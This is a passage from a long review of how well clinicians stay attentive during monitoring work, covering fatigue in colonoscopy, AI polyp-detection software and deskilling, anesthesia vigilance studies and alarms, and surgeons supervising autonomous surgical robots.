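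Marcondes and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to hurry. The doctors they studied took 11.6 minutes to withdraw the camera in the first case and 9.6 minutes in the ninth. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, a comparison of 107 endoscopists, each extra minute of inspection was associated with a detection rate about 1.5 points higher. At that rate, withdrawing two minutes faster would lower detection by three points, close to the 2.7-point drop that Marcondes and colleagues found. The timing fits less well, because withdrawal got steadily shorter from the first case onward but detection did not drop until the ninth. Hurry and fatigue are also hard to separate, since a tired doctor may rush to finish.

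Endoscopists may also tire within a single case. *Association Between Longer Cecal Intubation Time and Detection and Miss Rate*, a study of about 12,400 patients, reports that when the camera took longer to reach the far end of the bowel, endoscopists found fewer adenomas on the way back and missed more. The researchers suggest observer fatigue as one possible reason. The difficulty of the case could also explain the result, as it could in long operations, because a bowel that is hard to get through may also be hard to inspect.

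Fatigue probably reduces polyp detection on long, crowded lists, but on an ordinary list of five or six cases the effect is too small for even a very large study to find.

### A frame around the polyp

Computer-aided detection software analyzes the live camera video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, usually with a frame on the screen. The endoscopist decides whether the mark is right and whether to remove the tissue. Fatigue doesn't affect the software, but the software can only mark polyps that appear on camera.

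On average, AI software helps. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients, where the detection rate was 44.7 percent with the software and 36.7 percent without it. Some newer trials showed no such gain. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial of 914 patients, the rate was 34.5 percent with the software and 32.9 percent without it. In a trial of 1,373 people that finished enrolling in March 2025, summarized in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the rates were 54.7 and 53.9 percent. The software seems to add little for endoscopists who already find that many adenomas.

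The extra adenomas found with the software are mostly tiny. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, endoscopists found 413 adenomas of 5 millimeters or less with the software and 323 without it, but about the same number of larger ones either way. Few tiny adenomas become cancer. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software because its effect on cancer and deaths was so uncertain.

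### Does the software cancel the afternoon decline?

Lu and colleagues were the first to examine this, using 1,780 colonoscopies from two randomized trials that their hospital in Wuhan ran in 2019 and 2020. They compared the early part of each half day with the late part, which began at 11 a.m. or 3 p.m. Without an AI aid, the detection rate fell from 13.7 to 5.7 percent. With an aid, the rate was 23.0 percent early and 22.1 percent late, and the researchers concluded that AI could eliminate the decline.

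"AI" here refers to two systems. One marked polyps, and the other monitored how fast the endoscopist withdrew the camera and gave a reminder when the camera had slipped past part of the bowel. The table shows the detection rates for each.

| Aid | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Polyp marking | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Speed monitor | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

With polyp marking alone, detection still fell by more than ten points. The drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but that group had only 268 patients, and the estimated decline in odds was nearly as steep as with no aid. Marking seems to have raised detection all day without stopping the decline. The decline disappeared only with the speed monitor, which suggests that late in a session these endoscopists were moving too fast or leaving parts of the bowel unseen.

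The hourly figures without an aid fit this too. Detection was 3 percent in the hour after noon, recovered to about 10 percent between 1 and 3 p.m., and dropped to 2 percent for the rest of the afternoon. A break restored attention in Mackworth's experiments, so lunch may have done the same here. But people also hurry before lunch and before going home. The late-afternoon figure comes from finding adenomas in two of 98 patients, and the study took place in one hospital where many endoscopists were fairly inexperienced.

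Later results conflict. In the trial that counted tiny adenomas, the software raised the detection rate by 11.0 points before noon and 15.6 points after noon, as one would expect if it made up for fatigue. But in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a study of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) found a benefit only in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day. In those procedures, detection was 49.9 percent with the software and 39.4 percent without it. In later ones, it was 39.9 percent with the software and 40.9 percent without it.

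Huang and colleagues suggest that the software's benefit may have been smaller in later cases because of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing too many. That is plausible, but the published summary reports only how many adenomas the endoscopists found, not whether they ignored correct alerts. The difference could also be due to chance. It was 11.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12, judging from the confidence intervals. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that software helps most when the doctor is most tired.

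### When the software is off

Regular use of the software might also change how endoscopists search without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced the software in late 2021 and then turned it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

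In colonoscopies done without AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the software was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. Budzyń and colleagues think the endoscopists had come to rely on the software and searched with less focus when it was off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the software was on.

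Zhou points out that the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways the adjustment may not have captured, and that the researchers had no withdrawal times, so they could not check whether endoscopists were rushing. The two centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, possibly in part because their starting rates were high by chance.

Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier and more tired doctors could explain the drop in detection. This objection is weakened by the main reason for the rise, which is that Poland suspended its screening program and freed the centers to take patients from the waiting list. The endoscopists may have swapped one kind of colonoscopy for another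 without working any harder. But the swap could also have changed which patients they saw.

Detection was also lower than expected with the software on. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found on their own a few months earlier. In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 randomized trials, the same product raised detection by 26 percent. With similar patients and equally careful doctors, the Polish rate should have been nearly 36 percent. Either the endoscopists had become less careful even with the software on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A change in patients could also explain much of the drop in detection without the software.

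Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that endoscopists may shift effort from spotting polyps to exposing more of the bowel, which would be harmless as long as they can still spot polyps unaided. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials.

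### A tired person with a tireless aid

An invented example shows what such an aid can and can't do. Suppose a rested endoscopist brings 95 percent of polyps into view and notices 80 percent of those, while a tired one brings 85 percent into view and notices 70 percent. Suppose also that the software marks 90 percent of the visible polyps that the endoscopist overlooks, and that the endoscopist accepts every correct mark.

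| Polyps found | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 76% | 60% |
| With the software | 93% | 82% |

The software makes up for nearly all of the tired endoscopist's lapses in noticing. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from polyps that never appeared on the screen, and a speed monitor would help with those. If alert fatigue led the tired endoscopist to dismiss half of the correct marks, the 82 percent would fall to 71. The software would also help less if it tended to miss the same polyps as the endoscopist, such as flat ones.

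Suppose the tired endoscopist comes to rely on the software and notices only half of the visible polyps unaided. The share of polyps found barely changes with the software on, from 82 to 81 percent, but falls from 60 to 43 percent with it off. A hospital that looked only at results with the software on would miss this loss, which is a good reason to follow van de Sande and colleagues' advice to track detection separately with and without the software, and to schedule regular practice with it off.

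## How well do anesthesiologists keep watch over hours?

An anesthesiologist watches one patient for as long as the operation lasts, whereas an endoscopist searches for about ten minutes at a time. A ventilator breathes for the patient and pumps may deliver the drugs, while the anesthesiologist follows the readings and steps in when something changes. This job is the nearest medical precedent for a surgeon supervising a robot.

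An anesthesiologist's work is busy at the start and end of an operation and quiet in between. During induction, the anesthesiologist puts the patient to sleep and usually places a breathing tube. During maintenance, the patient is stable most of the time. During emergence, the anesthesiologist stops the drugs and wakes the patient. Slagle and others (2018) observed 319 operations at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In one group of 171, the median time was 15 minutes for induction, 148 for maintenance and 12 for emergence. Earlier studies had found that idle periods could fill up to 40 percent of a routine case, and in an unpublished survey almost 90 percent of anesthesia staff said they were bored at least occasionally.

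Even so, anesthesiologists do more than watch. In those 171 operations, staff typically spent about a quarter of their time on manual tasks, such as giving drugs, and another eighth on record-keeping. A surgeon who only supervises would have less to do.

"Vigilance" is the motto of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, but the profession was slow to study it. Edsall (1993), in *"Vigilance" Discussed by ASA Panel*, reports that the society's annual meeting first addressed the subject directly in 1992, in a panel that fewer than 50 people attended. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Fatigue & the Practice of Anesthesiology* suggests that a monitoring role may be especially vulnerable to fatigue.

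### Planting a false reading

Emergencies are too rare to use for measuring attention, so researchers add harmless signals during real operations. They show an abnormal value on the patient monitor or light a small lamp beside it, then time how long the clinician takes to respond.

For *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*, Loeb (1993) inserted 439 abnormal values during 60 operations and timed the responses of eight anesthesia residents. The residents took an average of 61 seconds to respond, and 56 percent of their detections came within the first minute. They missed 16 percent of the values, although each stayed on the screen for five minutes.

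The 61-second average must leave out the misses. If each miss had counted as 300 seconds, the misses alone would have contributed 48 of the 61 seconds, and the residents would have had to spot the other values far faster than they did. Including the misses this way would raise the average to about 99 seconds.

These figures don't mean that anesthesiologists overlook one real danger in six, because the planted value set off no alarm and had no bearing on the patient's health, so a busy resident had good reason to ignore it. In *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies* (Loeb, 1995), ten residents watched one of two numbers during each case, either a meaningless number for the value "10" or the patient's systolic blood pressure, which is usually near 120, for the value "444". A new signal came every 5 to 15 minutes.

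The residents' response times to the meaningless number were related to how much they looked at the monitor, and their response times to the false blood pressure were related to how busy they felt. Loeb concluded that a signal in a reading the clinician already needs may be a better test of vigilance. But a blood pressure of 444 is obviously false, and a slow fall from 120 to 85 would be harder to notice.

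### Busy, not bored

Loeb's eight residents responded more slowly and missed a larger share of the values during induction than during the long quiet stretch, which suggests that boredom was not the main threat. They were also slower with seriously ill patients than with healthy ones, although a sick patient should hold the attention better.

To find out why, Loeb studied ten residents during 73 operations and published the results in 1994. An observer recorded each time the resident looked toward the monitor during 15 minutes each of induction, maintenance and emergence. Residents spent less time looking at the monitor during induction than during maintenance, and each look was shorter. They usually looked several times before they noticed the abnormal value. Loeb thinks busy residents glance at the screen for one particular number and do not scan the rest. *Situation Awareness-Oriented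 Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* puts a typical glance at one or two seconds and cites evidence that adding information to a display makes people worse at spotting unexpected changes on it.

Teaching has a similar effect. Weinger, Reddy and Slagle (2004), in *Multiple Measures of Anesthesia Workload During Teaching and Nonteaching Cases*, measured how quickly clinicians noticed an alarm lamp during 24 operations. Those who were teaching had a heavier workload and took longer to notice the lamp than those who weren't. An attending surgeon who explains each step to a resident may likewise have less attention left for unexpected events.

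The evidence against boredom has limits. A resident who misses a number during induction may be correctly watching the patient's chest rise instead. Maintenance also lasts much longer than induction, so most misses could still come in this quiet period. If a signal came every ten minutes, a resident who missed 30 percent during a 15-minute induction and 13 percent during 148 minutes of maintenance would miss an average of 0.45 signals during induction and 1.9 during maintenance.

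A 15-minute sample of maintenance cannot show whether attention fades over the hours. The closest evidence comes from the Vanderbilt study, in which a red lamp lit up at random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes. After adjustment for other factors, responses were about 24 percent faster in long operations than in short ones (comparing the 75th percentile of length with the 25th). This is the opposite of what one would expect from Mackworth's clock test, perhaps because a long operation has proportionally more quiet time in which to look around. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and it compares different operations. Comparing responses early and late in the same maintenance period would be a better test.

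### Reading and email

Anesthesia staff often read during the quiet parts of an operation. Slagle and Weinger (2009), in *Effects of intraoperative reading on vigilance and workload during anesthesia care*, observed 172 operations and saw clinicians reading in 60 (35 percent). In those operations, they read for a quarter of the maintenance period but never during induction or emergence. They noticed the alarm lamp about as quickly in periods with reading as in periods without it.

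By the time of the Vanderbilt study, every operating room had a computer with internet access. The researchers told staff that they were studying distractions only after collecting all the data. They saw at least one self-chosen distraction in 54 percent of operations, most often personal use of the internet. The distractions took up only about 2 percent of the time in those operations and typically lasted two or three seconds.

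Responses to the lamp were 27 percent slower in operations *without* any distraction (interval 7 to 49 percent). Clinicians turn to email when they have little to do, which is also when they notice a lamp sooner, so this result doesn't show that email improves attention. There was no significant difference before the researchers adjusted for experience, type of surgery and other factors.

The study is also weaker evidence about distraction than it seems. In the periods the researchers classed as containing distractions, clinicians typically spent only about a third of the time on personal distractions. Many of the lamps would therefore have lit up while the clinician was doing something else, so the response times reflect quiet stretches of an operation more than moments when someone is absorbed in a message.

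Two anesthesiologists reviewed the records, and the video where necessary, to see whether distractions had contributed when something went wrong. They linked three distractions to such events but concluded that none had caused them. In one case, though, a resident was looking up the next patient while the current patient's heart rate fell to 38 beats a minute. The heart monitor's alarm was off, and by the time a separate pulse alarm alerted the resident, the patient's blood pressure was 81 over 44. The reviewers thought the distraction had probably delayed detection, but the study's summary omits this.

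It seems reasonable to let clinicians read when a patient is stable, since they can stop at once and would probably find another way to relieve boredom if reading were banned. A video game is harder to put down, and the study found too few such absorbing distractions to show whether they are safe.

### When a computer keeps the record

Anesthesia staff used to copy the patient's vital signs onto a paper chart every few minutes. Software now does this, which saves work but may make the clinician a passive participant. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* by randomly assigning 20 anesthesiologists in Hong Kong to automatic or handwritten records. Each took over the anesthesia in a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes.

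The main test of vigilance was whether anesthesiologists noticed the sound of the suction tube, which can signal bleeding. Those with automatic records and those who wrote records by hand both noticed 56.7 percent of the sounds. The group with automatic records rated their workload at 34 out of 100, compared with 47 for the other group, and left more complete records.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the software reduces workload without compromising vigilance, but their trial was too small to support the claim about vigilance. Each person heard only six sounds, and scores varied so widely that the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 30 points worse with the software to 30 points better. The researchers acknowledge that their test of situation awareness, on which both groups had a median of 89 percent, lacked power, but the vigilance result has the same problem.

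The simulation was also a poor imitation of a dull watch, because the sounds, nine telephone questions and three workload ratings meant that something happened about every two and a half minutes. The residents normally used the software at work, so writing by hand may have felt harder partly because they were out of practice. The trial shows that automatic records make an eventful 45 minutes easier, but it did not test how they affect attention in the fourth hour of an uneventful operation.

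### After a night without sleep

The surgical simulator tests lasted minutes, but Howard and others (2003) had 12 anesthesia residents care for a simulated patient for four hours. Each resident did this twice, once after at least 25 hours awake and once after four days of starting work at 10 a.m., which let them sleep over two hours longer than usual. The researchers used three kinds of signal to test the residents' vigilance and staged two clinical emergencies.

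The residents also took the psychomotor vigilance test. A supplement to the study, *Additional Derived Analyses of Psychomotor Vigilance Task Data*, gives their scores at different times. The table shows the median reaction time in milliseconds and the speed of each person's slowest tenth of responses, in responses per second.

| Time | Median, no sleep | Median, rested | Slowest tenth, no sleep | Slowest tenth, rested |
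|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | 243 | – | 2.89 | – |
| 2 a.m. | 262 | – | 2.64 | – |
| 6 a.m. | 350 | – | 1.45 | – |
| 8 a.m. | 365 | 236 | 1.29 | 2.98 |
| Noon | 283 | 236 | 1.85 | 2.93 |
| 2 p.m. | 311 | 236 | 1.29 | 2.92 |

At 8 a.m., the residents' slowest tenth of responses took roughly 800 milliseconds without sleep and 300 when rested. The fastest tenth differed much less, at 225 milliseconds and 190. Sleep loss usually produces this pattern, with very slow responses scattered among nearly normal ones. The residents also improved between 8 a.m. and noon despite being awake for four more hours, probably because the body clock was promoting wakefulness again.

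In the simulated operation, tired residents took longer to respond to the planted signals, but the difference was significant for only one of the three kinds of signal. Video showed more sleepy behavior, including apparent sleep, but they handled the emergencies about as well as when they were rested.

Research on surgeons shows the same split between attention and outcome, and testing the residents with emergencies may explain part of it. A sudden crisis wakes people up, so it tests how well they perform once they have noticed the problem. Slow, unnoticed bleeding would be a harder test for a tired anesthesiologist. With 12 residents and two emergencies, the study could also have missed a moderate decline in clinical skill. The rested residents had slept more than usual, so the difference between a sleepless night and an ordinary one is probably smaller than the study found.

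An earlier laboratory experiment tested watching more directly by asking residents to notice significant changes in a videotape of monitor readings. They scored an average of 57 when fatigued and 66 when rested. The tape lacked the other clues available in an operating room, such as the surgeon's voice or the patient's color, which might have made up for some of the loss.

Anesthesiologists' own accounts fit these results. *Work-related fatigue in anesthesia and intensive care medicine*, a German review, cites a survey in which 44 percent said they had made errors because of fatigue and 3 percent said such an error had harmed a patient. The review adds that tired clinicians sometimes recognize dangerous changes in a patient's circulation too late. Such surveys depend on people recognizing fatigue as the cause of an error, which they often can't do.

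### Do long shifts cost lives?

Dixit and others (2026) looked for harm to patients in the records of 1,648,720 operations at 36 American institutions. In 11,556 of them (0.7 percent), the attending anesthesiologist had already worked continuously in operating rooms for at least 16 hours when the case began. Like the best studies of surgeons, the study compared these cases with others handled by the same clinician. It also adjusted for the patient's health, the type of surgery, the time of day and whether the case was an emergency.

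The main outcome was death in the hospital or a major complication. After adjustment, it followed 12.1 percent of operations in the long work periods and 12.0 percent of the others. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, and its interval of −0.4 to 0.5 rules out a large harm but not a small one. Deaths alone were more common in the long work periods, at 1.3 percent against 1.0 percent (difference 0.3 points, interval 0.1 to 0.5).

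A newspaper could truthfully report this as 30 percent more deaths, but that figure should appear alongside the null result for the main outcome. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Lange Schichten in der Anästhesiologie könnten Patientensicherheit gefährden* (2026) mentions the null result in its first paragraph and has a milder headline, that long shifts could endanger patients. The 30 percent increase amounts to one more death in about 330 operations, or 35 more among the 11,556, with an interval of about 12 to 58.

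Deaths were also one of eight secondary outcomes that ReachMD lists. If there were no real effects, eight independent tests would have about a 7 percent chance of producing at least one *p*-value as low as the one for deaths (0.009). That makes the finding suggestive, and it shouldn't be dismissed, because most of the other secondary outcomes pointed the same way without reaching significance.

When the researchers counted any work period of 12 hours or more as long, the main outcome was 1.1 points more common (interval 0.8 to 1.5). With a threshold of 20 hours, they found no difference. This weakens the case for fatigue more than any other finding, because fatigue should have done more harm at the higher threshold. An anesthesiologist who starts at 7 a.m. reaches 12 hours at 7 p.m., when the body clock still supports wakefulness, and 20 hours at 3 a.m., when it does not. However, far fewer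 operations reached the 20-hour threshold, so that estimate must be less precise.

Something other than fatigue may raise the risk after 12 hours. Anesthesiologists often stay that late because the day's operations overran or urgent cases came in, and recording only whether a case was an emergency captures little of how ill the patient was. However, another analysis, which divided the hours into bands, found higher risk between 16 and 20 hours, so not all the results count against fatigue.

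The records show when anesthesiologists signed in to cases, but not what else they did or how they had slept the night before. In *The impact of 24-h shift on cardiac anesthesia fellows*, 18 anesthesiologists who wore wristbands through 24-hour shifts slept little and were sleepier by the end, but two people who work the same hours can get very different amounts of rest.

### One anesthesiologist, several rooms

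In the United States, one anesthesiologist often directs anesthesia care in several operating rooms at once (University of Michigan, *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*). A nurse anesthetist or resident gives the anesthesia in each room, and the anesthesiologist moves between them.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, averaged the number of rooms the anesthesiologist covered at once over the course of each operation. An anesthesiologist who covered two rooms for the first two hours and four for the third would average about 2.7. They then matched similar operations in 23 hospitals, which gave them a sample of 578,815 patients.

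| Average rooms covered | Patients | Death or major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Having an anesthesiologist cover more than three operating rooms, rather than up to two, was associated with about one more harmed patient in every 145. The remaining 48,555 patients had an anesthesiologist who covered only their operation, but the published summary gives no rate of harm for them.

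An anesthesiologist covering several rooms could be needed in two at once. Suppose each room needs the anesthesiologist in person 15 percent of the time, roughly the share that induction and emergence took up in the 171 Vanderbilt operations. If the needs are independent, then whenever one room needs the anesthesiologist, the chance that another does too is 15 percent with two rooms, 28 percent with three and 39 percent with four. Hospitals can lower these chances by staggering start times, but an emergency can still arise while another room needs the anesthesiologist.

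The study was not randomized, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than reported. Hospitals that assign their anesthesiologists more rooms at once may be short of other staff too, which would exaggerate the effect. Schedulers may give fewer rooms to an anesthesiologist with a very sick patient, which would understate it. The harm may also come less from divided attention than from help that arrives a few minutes late.

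### What protects the patient when attention slips

An alarm shortens the search that took Loeb's residents a minute. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure* cites a similar study by Morris and Montano in which clinicians responded to sound alarms in one second and to visual alarms in six. Such delays can matter because even short episodes of low blood pressure are linked to kidney and heart damage.

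The American Society of Anesthesiologists requires audible alarms on the pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen in the blood, during every anesthetic. Many oximeters also beep with each heartbeat, at a pitch that drops as the oxygen level drops. According to *Pulse Oximetry*, anesthesiologists in simulations noticed and acted on low oxygen sooner with a variable pitch than with a fixed one. The variable pitch should help most during induction, when the anesthesiologist is looking elsewhere.

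Alarms protect the patient only if people leave them on and trust them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that manufacturers deliberately make alarms too sensitive, so many are false, which can lead to alert fatigue. It is still unclear how strongly the number of alarms affects how people respond. In the Vanderbilt resident's case, the pulse alarm worked when the heart monitor's alarm was off, which shows why a second, independent alarm is worthwhile.

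Relief by a colleague helps when an anesthesiologist may be falling asleep, a problem that alarms can't fix. A planned daytime handover seems to do no great harm, and a short break keeps the same clinician on the case. Relief should be most valuable at night, when the drive to sleep is strongest, but hospitals also have the fewest people to provide it then.

Regular small tasks may keep a clinician engaged between events. An anesthesia nurse interviewed for *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* described repeatedly checking pulse, blood pressure, oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, drugs given, and signs of bleeding in the same order, and questioning every finding. Such a routine makes the clinician scan the whole display, which Loeb's busy residents did not do. These studies did not test whether the routine shortens response times, but researchers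 could do so by planting signals in operations with and without it.

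## Can a surgeon stay attentive while a robot operates on its own?

Nobody seems to have measured how vigilant surgeons stay while supervising a robot that carries out part of an operation by itself. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 experiments in which a robot autonomously assisted a surgeon, usually by steering the camera. The experiments covered workload, speed and ease of use, but not vigilance, and the surgeons were mostly busy operating at the time. The reviewers excluded another 41 papers that did not report on human factors.

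The best available evidence comes from people who supervise automated cars and aircraft. How far it applies to surgeons depends on what the robot does, for how long, and how quickly a mistake can harm the patient.

### Robots that already work alone

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes four levels of control. Under direct control, the robot only copies the surgeon's hand movements, as the da Vinci does. Under shared control, the surgeon and the robot guide the tool together. Under supervised autonomy, the robot makes the movements while the surgeon oversees them, as happens in an autonomous phase. Under full autonomy, the surgeon would have no role during the operation, but no robot in use works that way. Most commercial systems still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January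 2026.

Several of the exceptions work on bone, which keeps its shape, so a scan taken before the operation still matches the patient during it. ROBODOC mills the cavity for an artificial joint. The surgeon fixes titanium pins in the leg as landmarks, and the patient has a CT scan. Software plans the cuts, and the surgeon checks the plan. The surgeon then supervises the milling, which usually takes well under an hour. The Mako system uses shared control. The surgeon moves the cutter by hand, and the robot resists when the cutter reaches the edge of the planned area.

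In waterjet treatment of an enlarged prostate, the robot works on its own for a much shorter time. The surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, then holds down a foot pedal while the robot steers the jet. In the main randomized trial, published in 2018, cutting took about four minutes. The CyberKnife, which treats tumors with radiation, also follows a plan that a doctor has adjusted and approved. Its sessions often last half an hour or more, but it doesn't touch the patient.

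In all these treatments, the person supervising mainly watches for a mismatch between the plan and the patient, such as a leg that has shifted. A four-minute phase is probably too short for a vigilance decrement. Robots that operate on soft tissue would be harder to supervise, because the tissue moves and changes shape. The newest ones choose each movement based on the camera image, so the surgeon has no complete plan to check in advance.

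### SRT-H and the systems of 2026

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SRT-H, the best-known of these robots, on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, the most delicate part of removing it. *ImitateCholec*, a collection of training recordings from 34 other pig gallbladders, divides this phase into 17 tasks, and SRT-H completed all of them on all eight organs.

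The software has two parts. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five most recent camera frames and produces an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The second part turns that instruction into about two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot paused for people to load clips and change instruments, and that it was nearly 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison.

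Even after eight successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in three. The project's web page, also called *SRT-H* (2025), notes that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 17 only 84 percent of the time. Organs outside the body also don't bleed or move with breathing.

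The robot corrected its own mistakes about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one of the project's videos, it reaches for both tubes with a clip meant for only one, then adjusts. Self-correction is a strength, but it makes supervision harder. A surgeon who has watched the robot recover from hundreds of mistakes will learn to wait for it to correct itself, and may intervene too late when it doesn't.

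Robots have since operated by themselves in live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot in Seoul that learned appendix removal from 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four live rabbits. It then completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. The surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognize the phase had failed with the camera used during live operations. The robot could turn on its electric cutting current only if five conditions were met, one of which depended on a switch the operator controlled.

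Other work from 2026 is further from autonomous surgery in patients. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a da Vinci research robot, partly on ordinary surgical videos, to pick up a needle and cut tissue in gallbladder surgery, and tested it on models and animal tissue outside the body. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but a senior surgeon controlled the operating robot from a console. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that surgeons still control the da Vinci's instruments and camera in hospitals, and expects robots to take over narrowly defined steps first.

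### Why does watching fail?

Psychologists disagree about why people miss more the longer they watch, and their theories make different predictions for surgery. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching drains mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. People rate dull watching tasks as demanding, and blood flow in the brain drops as their detection gets worse. If this theory is right, a surgeon who has already operated for three hours would start an autonomous phase with fewer mental resources left. The surgeon would first miss faults that are hard to see, such as slow bleeding behind an instrument. Rest and a clearer picture would help the surgeon notice faults, while extra tasks would make them harder to notice.

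According to underload theories, attention suffers because monitoring is too undemanding. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) describe Young and Stanton's version, in which a person's attentional capacity shrinks when demands are low and grows when they rise. If so, even a well-rested surgeon could have too little capacity when the robot suddenly fails. Extra work during monitoring would help up to a point, and the most dangerous time would be just after the surgeon takes control.

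According to a third theory, the watcher's mind wanders. A surgeon who has seen a robot clip the same artery 200 times may be looking at the screen but thinking about the next patient. If so, experts might lose focus more than beginners, because a familiar scene needs less thought. An interruption should bring attention back at once, as the telephone message did in Mackworth's experiment. A camera that tracks the surgeon's gaze could easily miss the lapse, because the surgeon may still be looking at the screen.

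Driving studies give some support to both the resource and underload theories. Cabrall and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Beggiato and others in which drivers found constantly supervising a partly automated car more exhausting than either driving it themselves or riding in a more automated one. This fits the resource theory, in which watching is hard work. But *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers were more fatigued after 50 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do than when they had a memory task during an automated drive. If watching drained a fixed supply of resources, adding a second task should have made drivers more fatigued, not less.

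The theories could all be partly right. A surgeon tired from operating may find it harder to stay focused, and an idle phase gives their mind more chance to wander. For a hospital, the most important disagreement is whether a supervising surgeon should have more to do or less. An experiment could test this by giving some surgeons a small, relevant task during an autonomous phase and comparing how many planted faults each group notices.

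### Why rare faults are easy to miss

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they are fully alert. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

Part of the explanation is that anyone watching for faults needs a threshold for how suspicious something must look before they act. When faults are rare, nearly everything that looks suspicious turns out to be harmless, so the watcher raises the threshold. Cabrall and colleagues note that Broadbent and Gregory proposed a similar shift in 1965 to explain why people report fewer signals late in a long watch.

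Signal detection theory puts numbers on this. Suppose a surgeon rates how wrong each scene looks. Normal scenes average 0 on this scale and faulty ones average *d*, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If *p* is the share of scenes with a fault, the threshold that gives the fewest errors in total is

*d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*.

When *d* = 3, faults are fairly easy to tell from normal scenes, and a surgeon who uses this threshold catches 93 percent of them if half the scenes are faulty. With the same eyesight and alertness, the surgeon catches 78 percent if one scene in ten is faulty and 49 percent if one in a hundred is.

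But this threshold treats a missed fault and a needless stop as equally bad, which is wrong for surgery. If a missed fault is 100 times as harmful and one scene in a hundred has a fault, the best threshold drops back to about 1.5. The surgeon again catches 93 percent of faults, but also stops the robot more often. Among 1,000 scenes with ten faults, a surgeon who minimizes total errors would catch about five faults and stop the robot needlessly once, while the more cautious surgeon would catch nine and stop it needlessly about 66 times.

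Few surgeons would put up with that many interruptions, and colleagues waiting for the operating room might complain. Hospitals that want surgeons to catch rare faults would therefore have to make stopping the robot quick and harmless, and not blame surgeons for doing it.

Surgeons would also get little practice at handling the robot's errors. If a robot made a serious error in one of every 500 autonomous phases, a surgeon who supervised 200 phases a year would see one about every two and a half years. A more reliable robot would give them even less practice. Simulators could help by showing surgeons faults far more often than they occur in real operations.

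### Drivers and pilots who take over

In the takeover experiment closest to surgery, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) attached a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci console and linked the controls to a driving simulator (*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*). The 15 participants were licensed drivers aged 21 to 34, not surgeons.

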